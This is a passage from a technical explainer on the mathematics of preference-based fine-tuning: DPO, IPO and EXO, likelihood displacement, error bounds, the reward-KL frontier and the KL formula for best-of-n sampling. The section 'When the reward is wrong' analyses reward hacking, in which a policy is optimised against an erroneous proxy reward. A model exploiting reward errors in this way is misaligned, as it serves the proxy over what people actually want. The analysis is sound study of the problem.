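The preference model also determines how much a strong preference counts. Under Bradley-Terry, raising the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues question whether the second improvement should count as much as the first. They propose identity preference optimization (IPO), in which the reward of a response is the probability that a labeler prefers it to a random response from the data. This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is defined even when preferences form a cycle.

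One experiment compared DPO and IPO on four actions, some of which beat one another in a cycle. At β = 0.1, DPO reportedly chose an action that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time, while IPO chose an action that beats every rival 75% of the time. The DPO loss alone doesn't explain DPO's choice, because when all pairs are equally common, the scores that minimize the loss rank actions by their average win rate, which is 75% for IPO's choice and about 50% for DPO's. The difference may come from how the experiment sampled pairs or how long training ran.

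### Unanimous preferences

No finite reward fits best when labelers always agree. If everyone prefers y₁ to y₂, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the difference between their scores is infinite. The optimal policy then never produces y₂, however large the KL coefficient β is.

Small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair that only one labeler has judged is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three actions a, b and c, where a had beaten b and c, and b had beaten c, once each. Over 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy moved to always choosing a at every β they tried. The probability of an action that had never won a comparison went to zero in the same way. They consider this case more common in real data, since most possible responses appear rarely or once.

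IPO avoids the problem by giving each comparison a finite target:

L_IPO = ( log[ π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ] − log[ π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

If the reference policy gives each of two actions probability 0.5 and the preference for y₁ is unanimous, the IPO policy chooses y₁ with probability σ(0.5/β). This is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, whereas the policy that minimizes the DPO loss always chooses y₁.

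β still affects DPO in a training run of ordinary length. Once the policy assigns 99% probability to a unanimous preference, the implicit reward gap is 4.6, and widening it further can lower the loss by only 0.01. At that same loss, the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 4.6 when β = 1 and by 46 when β = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early limits the damage. They also explain that standard RLHF suffers less because trainers regularize the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite scores that would fit the data best. Their evidence comes from problems with three or four actions, and they leave tests on language models to future work.

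### A policy that can't represent π*

Maximizing J means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), as the second section showed. *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) shows that DPO corresponds to minimizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The paper extends the DPO loss from two responses to K responses drawn from the reference policy, and replaces the labeler's choice with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). As K goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of KL(π* ‖ π). The direction matters only when the network can't represent π*. Ji and colleagues doubt that a network always can, citing a computational complexity proof that models generating one token at a time can't match every distribution of this form.

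The earlier example of a policy that must choose two tokens independently shows how much the wrong direction can lower J. Suppose AA and BB earn a reward of 4, AB and BA earn 0, and the reference gives all four equal probability. At β = 1, the policy's highest possible J is 2.65, which it reaches by choosing A (or B) with probability 0.98 at both positions.

DPO doesn't find that policy, even with unlimited comparisons from the reference. Each time AA beats AB, training raises the probability of A in the second position, and each time BB beats BA, it raises the probability of B there. These changes cancel, so the trained policy stays at even odds for both tokens. Its J is 2.00, the same as before training.

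Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimization (EXO), which draws K responses from the reference and computes two distributions over them, one proportional to π/π_ref and the other to exp(r/β). Training minimizes the KL divergence of the first from the second. They prove that as K goes to infinity, each gradient step points in the same direction as the gradient of J, whatever the form of the policy. They report that EXO outperformed DPO and PPO on a controlled sentiment task and on summarization, dialogue and instruction following, whether it learned from a reward model or from preference pairs.

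The theorem explains the results with pairs less well because it concerns many responses per prompt. In the two-token example, EXO applied to pairs also ends at even odds for both tokens. Another difference from DPO might matter more. To avoid infinite values, the version of EXO for human comparisons treats each label as slightly uncertain and gives the preferred response a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. This makes the target for a unanimous pair finite, as in IPO.

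### Comparisons that leave out responses

The DPO loss depends on the reference policy only through the recorded responses, so it places no direct limit on the probability of any response that nobody compared. Suppose the labelers in the three-response example compare only the second and third responses, and 88% prefer the third. Every policy in the table fits these comparisons equally well.

| Policy at β = 1 | Response 1 (reward 0) | Response 2 (reward 1) | Response 3 (reward 3) | J |
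|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 0.87 |
| Never gives response 1 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.596 | 0.52 |
| Gradient descent from the reference | 0.754 | 0.099 | 0.146 | 0.42 |
| Almost always gives response 1 | 0.990 | 0.004 | 0.006 | −0.29 |

The third row assumes that each response has its own adjustable log-probability, up to normalization, and that training starts from the reference. Training then raises the third response's probability and lowers the second's by the same factor, while the first's changes only through renormalization. The resulting J is barely above the reference's 0.40. The second response loses more than half of its probability, although π* would raise it, because no training comparison showed that it beats the first.

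Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the same kind of example for their own loss, IPO, and note that it has infinitely many solutions. Their proof of a unique optimum therefore assumes that the data can include every response the reference can produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) constructs a case with three responses, one of them missing from the comparisons, in which a policy fits the IPO loss exactly and has a J of minus infinity. The penalty is infinite only when the policy gives a response that the reference can't produce, but a finite penalty can also be severe. Moving 90% of the probability to a response that the reference gives once in a billion samples produces a divergence of about 18 nats.

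A reward model doesn't learn the true score of a missing response either. But when a trainer then maximizes J by reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own samples, and the objective subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each sample's reward. If training drifts toward a response that the reference almost never gives, this deduction grows until it outweighs the gain in reward, unless the reward model gives the response a very high score. DPO has no comparable correction during training.

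Rafailov and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing the compared responses from the reference policy. For a public dataset whose source model wasn't available, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the data. But the data still includes only a few responses per prompt, and the trained model's behavior on all the others depends on how the network generalizes.

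### Why preferred responses can lose probability

Preferred responses sometimes become less probable during DPO training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't change if both fall by the same amount.

Some decline in the log-probabilities of the compared responses is correct. When these responses come from the reference policy, the average of log(π*/π_ref) over all of them is −KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which is never positive. In the three-response example at β = 1, it is −0.47. The log-probability of preferred responses also falls by 0.27 nats on average, because most comparisons are between two poor responses and one of them must be preferred. The probability they lose goes to the rare response with a reward of 3.

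The decline is harmful when the probability moves to worse responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the decline likelihood displacement and shows that probability can move from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. The paper finds that this happens when the two responses in a comparison are similar. For example, if a labeler prefers one wording of a refusal to another, a step that lowers the probability of the rejected wording can make refusals in general less likely, because the same weights produce both. The formula for π* treats each response's probability as separately adjustable, so it doesn't predict this effect.

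*Unintentional Unalignment* scores each comparison using the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two responses. Removing comparisons with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. A trainer can therefore look for this problem in the data before training, which is useful because the DPO loss can fall steadily while refusals are being lost.

A model can also fit the preferences and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In the three-response example, labelers prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time, but π* gives the second a probability of 0.285 and the first 0.294, because the reference favored the first by 2.8 to 1 and the reward difference isn't quite enough to reverse this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can likewise have zero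 IPO loss on a comparison and still give the rejected response the higher probability, if the reference's log odds for the preferred response over the rejected one are below −1/(2β). At β = 1, this happens whenever the reference makes the rejected response more than 1.65 times as likely as the preferred one. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly in these cases, so a test of whether DPO has learned the preferences should use the implicit reward, not the policy's probabilities.

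### Error bounds for DPO and reward-model training

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, ask how much true reward each method loses when it learns from n comparisons. Their analysis covers labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards between 0 and 1 that are a weighted sum of d_R known features, and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalization, a weighted sum of d_P features. The loss of reward is measured against π_best, the policy that maximizes the true reward with no penalty. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

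Reward model, then policy: β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R/n)

DPO: β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) + d_P/(βn)

The first term comes from the KL penalty, which keeps even a perfectly trained policy away from the best one. The second comes from limited data. Its form for DPO follows from the identity J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). An error of e in the implicit reward is an error of e/β in the log-probability. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the log-probability error, so J falls short of its maximum by about e²/β. With d_P parameters and n comparisons, e² is about d_P/n.

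Lowering β enlarges the data term in the DPO bound but shrinks the other term, so Nika and colleagues recommend setting β in proportion to √(d_P/n). With 100 comparisons per parameter, √(d_P/n) is 0.1, and setting β to that value makes the data term 0.1 too. At β = 0.01 the data term would be 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Both bounds also include factors, omitted here, that grow when the comparisons leave some combination of features nearly untested.

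Nika and colleagues conclude that, when d_R and d_P are equal, training a reward model is better with few comparisons and DPO is better with many. This conflicts with the equivalence that the derivation proves. If the reward and the policy use the same features, and the reference policy belongs to the same class, every reward corresponds to one policy with the same loss. Apart from limits on the size of the weights, both methods return the same policy from the same comparisons, so neither can lose more reward than the other. The difference between their bounds must come from how the proofs treat the two methods.

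Nika and colleagues' conclusion is more informative when the reward model and the policy have different dimensions. If a few features describe what people want but the policy needs many more to generate text, a reward model has fewer parameters to learn from the comparisons than the policy does. They expect this gap to be larger in problems with many steps, and extend the bounds to such problems when the transitions are deterministic.

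They also consider a true reward that no weighted sum of features matches exactly, with the best approximation off by at most ε on any response. The bound for reward-model training then gains 2ε, which no amount of data removes. The bound for DPO gains the smaller of 2ε and a term proportional to β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*), where π_θ is the best policy in the class. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can reduce this term by lowering β as the data grow, provided the divergence stays bounded. By the identity, β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*) is the amount by which π_θ falls short of the highest J. As β approaches zero, this becomes the gap between the highest possible reward and the policy's reward. The condition requires this gap to vanish, which happens only if the class contains policies that nearly always give the best response. DPO thus avoids the reward model's error when the policy class is flexible enough, which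 more data alone does not ensure.

### Training that stops short

The bounds above assume that the trainer solves each optimization problem exactly. Nika and colleagues also analyze gradient descent, in which the distance to the DPO solution shrinks at least as fast as (1 − β/n)^t after t steps, where n is the number of comparisons. For the reward model the factor is (1 − 1/n)^t, and the policy stage that follows converges much faster. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, DPO's guarantee requires about 100,000 steps to reduce the distance by a factor of e, compared with 10,000 for the reward model. Each step uses the whole dataset, so no realistic run on a language model would take that many. Real training can be faster than these worst-case guarantees, but they don't show that a DPO run has come close to its optimum.

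An unfinished run is also harder to interpret under DPO. In reinforcement learning on the penalized reward, each small exact gradient step raises J, so a run that stops early has still improved it. A DPO step reduces the error in predicting the labelers' choices, and J is guaranteed to reach its maximum only when that error reaches its minimum and the data cover every response. This is Ji and colleagues' main objection. The inversion formula describes π*, but DPO substitutes the current policy for π* from the first step, when the current policy still equals the reference.

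### Does the implicit reward match a trained one?

With the same β, comparisons and reference, DPO and RLHF should end at the same policy, so any difference between them in experiments comes from how each falls short of the ideal. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On a sentiment task, DPO also did better than PPO runs that had access to the true reward. Those runs had no reward model that could be wrong, so their disadvantage must come from the optimization. This suggests that DPO optimizes the objective efficiently, but it is little evidence of the quality of DPO's implicit reward.

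To see how well the learned preferences transfer, Rafailov and colleagues tested the summarization models on news articles without further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. PPO had also trained on unlabeled Reddit posts that DPO didn't use. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as initial evidence and leave open how the two methods compare more generally on unfamiliar inputs.

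A more direct test scores pairs of responses with the implicit reward and counts how often it agrees with the labelers. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark of reward models in which DPO-trained models often ranked pairs with competitive accuracy. They also used a DPO model's token-by-token log-ratios as a reward for PPO. This method matched standard PPO with an eighth of the data and outperformed DPO. It kept improving as they added data, while standard PPO leveled off.

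The last result is puzzling in theory, because the DPO model is already the optimal policy for its implicit reward at the β and reference used to train it. Ideal reinforcement learning on that reward would change nothing. The gains from Zhong and colleagues' method must come from something else, such as the small reward model they add or a different weight on the penalty. Their experiment shows that the implicit reward is a useful training signal, but it can't show that this reward equals the one a separate model would learn.

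Knowing that two reward models rank responses the same way doesn't settle that question either, because the optimal policy depends on the size of every reward difference. Suppose a second reward model scores the three responses 0, 1 and 1.5 instead of 0, 1 and 3. Both models rank every pair the same way, but at β = 0.25 the optimal policy gives the third response a probability of 0.998 under the original scores and 0.58 under the new ones.

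## The most reward attainable at a given KL divergence

Comparing two training methods on reward alone is misleading if one has moved its policy much further from the reference policy. A fair comparison needs the reward-KL frontier, the curve of the highest expected reward any policy can reach at each KL divergence. The optimal policy π* traces this curve as β falls.

### The slope of the frontier

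The first section showed that no policy with the same divergence as π*, or a smaller one, has a higher expected reward. Dymetman proves the counterpart: among all policies with the same expected reward as π*, π* has the smallest divergence from the reference. For any such policy π,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π*)

The last term is the part of π's divergence that adds no reward. In the three-response example, π* at β = 1 has an expected reward of 1.55 and a divergence of 0.68 nats. A policy that never gives the second response can reach the same expected reward by giving the third response 52% of the time, but its divergence is 1.03 nats, so 0.35 nats of it add no reward.

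As 1/β rises, log π*(y) changes at the rate r(y) − E_π*[r]. Multiplying this by π*(y) · r(y) and summing over responses shows that the expected reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*. The KL divergence rises at a rate equal to that variance divided by β, so the expected reward increases by β per additional nat, matching the slope found in the first section.

In the example, the variance of the reward is 0.54 under the reference, 1.68 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 0.25. Raising 1/β has the largest effect when the policy still divides its probability between good and bad responses, and almost no effect once the policy nearly always gives the best response.

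### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the rewards of responses sampled from the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) and renormalizing shifts its mean by s²/β and leaves its variance at s². The expected reward therefore rises at the constant rate s² as 1/β increases, which gives

gain = E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = s²/β

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = s²/(2β²)

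Eliminating β gives the square-root law:

gain = s · √( 2 · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) )

A gain of one standard deviation thus requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires 2 nats, and a gain of four requires 8. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, the highest possible gain would be 4.5 standard deviations.

For any other distribution with a finite Z, the formula still approximates the start of the frontier, because the reward's variance under π* is close to its variance under the reference while β is large. Further along, the frontier depends on the tail of the reward distribution, which is hard to observe. At the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, normal rewards would imply a gain of 10 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 50 nats. A normal distribution produces a value that far above its mean about once in 10²³ samples, so nobody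 could check whether real rewards follow a normal distribution that far out.

### The square root in real training runs

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in practice in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used PPO to train language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against reward models trained on human preferences between an assistant's answers. During training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. When all the policies trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.001, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

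They attribute the straight line to small changes in the policy, for which reward grows linearly and KL divergence quadratically with the size of the change. They infer that the changes stayed small for most of the training. However, they mention divergences of up to about 100 nats, and a response typical of a policy even 20 nats away is hundreds of millions of times rarer under the reference than under that policy.

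The change can still be small at each token. In the earlier example of 100 independent choices between A and B, the reward has a standard deviation of 5 under the reference. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 11.1 nats from the reference and gains 23.1 in expected reward, close to the 23.6 given by the square-root law. The law is still accurate at this divergence because each choice contributes only 0.11 nats and the sum of many independent choices is close to normal.

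A straight line through PPO's results doesn't show where the frontier is, since a method that always falls short of the frontier by the same factor could also produce a straight line. Bai and colleagues guessed that their line might be an upper bound on the reward at each KL divergence.

### An upper bound for every policy

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of this form for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, there must be some σ such that the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(r − m)) is at most λ²σ²/2 for every real λ, where r is the reward and m is its mean.

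The bound follows from the theorem about π*. The maximum of J is β log Z, which the condition limits to m + σ²/(2β). For any policy π, this gives

E_π[r] − m ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + σ²/(2β)

The inequality holds at every β, so one can choose the β that makes the right side smallest, σ/√(2 KL). The result is

E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

The bound holds for every policy, whatever the training method. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm can't exceed it and that only a reference with heavier reward tails can raise it. For sub-gamma tails, one class of heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence. A reference that occasionally writes an outstanding response therefore leaves more room for improvement than one with the same average reward whose responses are all mediocre.

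The σ in the bound can be larger than the standard deviation s. Rewards that lie in a range of width R satisfy the condition with σ = R/2, so σ = 1.5 works for the three-response example, where s is only 0.73. At β = 1 the bound is 1.75, well above the gain of 1.149. The square-root law with s in place of σ gives 0.857, which is too low. The law is therefore a good approximation for only some rewards, and the frontier may stay below the bound.

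### The exact gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a study from Apple, give an exact expression for the gain that requires no assumption about the tails:

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β · [ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) ]

The proof starts from r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging r under π* gives β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β log Z, and averaging it under the reference gives −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first removes Z and leaves β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the two KL divergences. Song and Zhu's equation for two optimal policies reduces to this identity when one of them is the reference, which is the optimal policy at infinite β.

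The three-response example confirms the identity. The table compares the exact gain with the square-root law, using the reference's standard deviation of 0.73.

| β | KL(π* ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π*) | Gain (β times the sum) | Square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 1.149 | 0.857 |
| 0.25 | 2.980 | 7.406 | 2.596 | 1.794 |

The gain exceeds the square-root law because the best response is rare. As π* shifts toward that response, the variance of the reward grows at first, so the expected reward rises faster than it would if rewards were normally distributed.

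Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their identity disproves the square-root scaling and that no policy can achieve Mroueh's bound. Both statements are too strong. With normal rewards, the two divergences both equal s²/(2β²), so β times their sum is s²/β. This is the gain that the square-root law gives, and π* attains Mroueh's bound at every β. The identity is compatible with the square root because β falls as the KL divergence grows. The table shows that the square-root law does not hold for all rewards, but this does not contradict its use as an upper bound.

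### Predicting the frontier before training

The identity can't be used directly to predict the gain, because both divergences involve π*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference policy:

gain = Cov( r, exp(r/β)/Z )

The second quantity is π*/π_ref, the factor by which π* changes each response's probability. The gain and the divergence are estimated from n responses to a prompt, sampled from the reference and scored. Each response's weight is exp(r/β) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all n responses. The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the ordinary average. The estimated divergence is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β). Repeating the calculation with other values of β gives the whole frontier from the same scored samples, with no training.

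Soft best-of-n uses these weights to choose a response, so the estimate also needs about exp(KL) samples. It becomes unreliable at small β, when a few high-scoring samples have almost all the weight. With ten draws in the three-response example, there is a 60% chance that the best response never appears, in which case the estimated frontier has a maximum reward of 1 instead of 3.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives the divergence estimated from n samples as log n minus the entropy of the weights, so the estimate can never exceed log n. This limit is 6.91 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.21 for 10,000, however large the true divergence of π* from the reference is.

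Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt, and their estimated frontiers end at 9.14 nats on one task and 7.96 on the other. The 9.14 endpoint is so close to the ceiling of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats that it probably reflects the number of samples. They found that estimates from 10 or 100 samples understated the reward and ended at too small a KL divergence, while those from 1,000 and 10,000 nearly coincided over most of the range. They conclude that about 1,000 samples are enough, but this can be true only below 6.91 nats, the ceiling for 1,000 samples.

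The errors at least have a predictable direction. Phan and colleagues prove that soft best-of-n has an expected gain equal to the average estimated gain, and that its output diverges from the reference by no more than the average estimated divergence. Because soft best-of-n is a procedure that can actually be run, the true frontier can't lie below the average estimate, though it can lie above it.

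### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO compared with the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with their own estimate of the frontier on two tasks, safety and summarization. For safety, they used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful responses. The reference was Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the reward model was a version of Zephyr-7B trained on human judgments of safety. For summarization, they used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with one 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reference and another as the reward model.

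They varied β from 0.01 to 10 to trace the frontier. For best-of-n, they varied n from 1 to 10,000. They also trained 28 GRPO and 28 PPO models with different settings. The table gives the largest reward gain within the range of divergences the estimated frontier covers.

| Method | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, highest of all runs | 2.117 | 0.282 |
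| PPO, highest of all runs | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n reached 98% and 99% of the frontier's maximum on the two tasks. GRPO reached about three quarters on both, and PPO reached about three quarters on BeaverTails and just over half on TL;DR. The PPO figure for TL;DR comes from a run that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered too noisy for their main comparison, so they used a different run there, which gained 0.187.

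The close match between the frontier and best-of-n in this table is partly an artifact of the estimate. At the smallest β, the estimated frontier approaches the reward of the best of 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-n returns when n is 10,000. The two would nearly coincide even if the true frontier were much higher. Smaller divergences give better evidence because the estimate is reliable there. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that best-of-n lies on or near the frontier at those divergences too, for reasons the next section explains.

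They also report that PPO and GRPO fall well below the frontier at every divergence they tested, and attribute this to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The frontier, like the theorem, doesn't account for the limits of a real network, so even perfect training might leave a model below it. The settings they tried may also have been poor, particularly for PPO, whose gains on TL;DR ranged from 0.011 to 0.214.

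Best-of-n avoids these difficulties by leaving the model unchanged. However, to reach the right end of the frontier, it must generate 10,000 responses for each one it returns, whereas a trained model generates only one.

### When the reward is wrong

The frontier measures the reward that the trainer optimizes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call this the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the gold reward, which perfectly represents what people want. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an error e(x,y), the optimal policy for the proxy is the optimal policy for the gold reward, multiplied by exp(e/β) and renormalized. A smaller β therefore increases the effect of the errors on the policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss of gold reward grows as the errors get larger and as β falls, and they offer this as an explanation of reward hacking.

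The conclusion holds for only some errors. Suppose a proxy overrates the first of the three responses, whose gold reward is 0. The table gives the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward at the same β.

| Proxy score of response 1 | Loss at β = 4 | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 1.46 | 2.99 |

If the proxy gives the worst response a score of 4, it prefers that response to the best one, which scores 3, and the loss approaches its maximum of 3 as β falls. If the proxy gives the worst response a score of 2, it still ranks the best response first, so the loss eventually disappears as β approaches zero. Some errors raise the gold reward. For example, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the proxy's optimal policy moves further along the gold reward's own frontier.

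Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss when rewards are bounded. The limit is the standard deviation of the gold reward times the root-mean-square error of the proxy, both computed over the reference policy's responses, times a factor that depends on β. For rewards between −1 and 1, the factor from their proof is e² ≈ 7.4 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. The limit is therefore useful only when β is large, even if the proxy is accurate on the reference policy's typical responses.

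They use this limit to explain why averaging several reward models helps. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero on every response, the root-mean-square error of the average of k models shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so the loss of gold reward shrinks at least that fast. They list the assumption of zero average error as a limitation. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share mistakes, and averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between models.

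In their analysis of preference data, Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a case in which the data cannot correct the error. Suppose labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 10 to the score of every helpful answer changes none of the predicted preferences, so a reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still greatly overrate helpful answers to dangerous requests. The researchers therefore argue that reward training should record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In this case, it would also work, and be simpler, to have labelers compare enough helpful answers with refusals, since the frequency of their choices would determine the missing difference in score.

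## Best-of-n sampling and its KL formula

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. This simple method can compete with reinforcement learning. Hilton and Gao report in *Measuring Goodhart's law* (OpenAI, 2022) that best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement learning version of WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. They add that this may be partly because the model could visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one.

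### The distribution of the returned response

Let F(y) be the probability that a response sampled from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The returned response scores no higher than y exactly when all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n therefore returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show. F(y) and F⁻(y) differ by π_ref(y|x), so for a response that the reference rarely gives, the result is very nearly

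π_n(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

At n = 100, the best possible response becomes 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. A response that beats 99% of samples becomes 37 times as likely, and one that beats 95% becomes only 0.6 times as likely.

In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so the values of F are 0.70, 0.95 and 1. Best-of-2 returns the responses with probabilities 0.490, 0.4125 and 0.0975.

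### The KL formula and the win rate

Under the reference policy, F(y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 30% of samples have an F below 0.3 and so on for every other fraction. Under best-of-n, F(y) has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log F is −1/n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·Fⁿ⁻¹) under best-of-n, which gives

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

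Stiennon and colleagues gave this formula in a footnote in 2020, and OpenAI's note popularized the reasoning behind it. The divergence of best-of-n is less than log n, the divergence of a policy that keeps only the top 1/n of the reference's responses. Best-of-n is less strict than that cutoff because all n draws are sometimes mediocre. When n is large, its divergence is lower by almost one nat.

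The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that the response it returns beats a single fresh sample from the reference. The n draws and the fresh sample all come from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

| n | KL from the reference (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
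| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

As with soft best-of-n, each additional nat of KL divergence requires almost three times as many draws, so best-of-n can't move far from the reference policy with a reasonable number of draws.

Neither the reward nor the model appears in these formulas, because best-of-n uses the scores only to rank responses. Doubling or cubing every score doesn't change which response is chosen. A fixed n therefore gives the same divergence on every prompt where the formula holds, unlike a fixed β.

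Ranks also reduce the number of samples needed to measure how well best-of-n works. To evaluate best-of-100 from 1,000 samples, OpenAI weights each sample by the number of possible subsets of 100 in which it ranks first. This gives a less noisy estimate than splitting the samples into ten groups of 100 and averaging the winners, and the same samples can be used for every n up to 1,000.

### When the formula is too high

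Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound. We can see why by giving each response an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its reference probability, with the intervals ordered by reward. Sampling from the reference is then the same as picking a uniformly random number and returning the response whose interval contains it, and best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. The KL divergence of the largest number's distribution from that of a single number is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Replacing the number with a response discards its position within the interval, and discarding information can never raise a KL divergence. The true divergence is close to the bound when every response has a tiny reference probability, and falls well below it when the best response has a large one.

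Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely outcomes, like responses A and B earlier. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its divergence approaches but never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000. In the three-response example, the true divergence at n = 2 is 0.097 nats, half the formula's 0.193. At n = 100 the true divergence is 2.95 and the formula gives 3.62, which is above the maximum possible value of ln 20 = 3.00.

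Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats for n = 100, but for n = 1,000 the bound is 2 nats, which is too loose to be very informative. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the best response, the error grows without limit, roughly as log(nε).

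Long answers usually have tiny probabilities, so the formula works well for them, but it can be too high for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on four hand-picked prompts. When the prompt left little room for variety, as with "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overestimated the KL divergence at n of about 20. One of their rewards was the response's own probability under the reference model. This is an especially hard test for the formula because it makes the best response the most common one.

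These error bounds assume that all rewards are distinct, but an automatic check that awards 1 or 0 breaks this assumption even when each individual response is rare. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time and ties are broken at random. Best-of-8 is then correct 83% of the time, with a divergence of 0.92 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the true divergence levels off at ln 5 ≈ 1.61. Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, would raise the divergence to about the formula's value without increasing the reward.

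To replace the formula, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the returned response:

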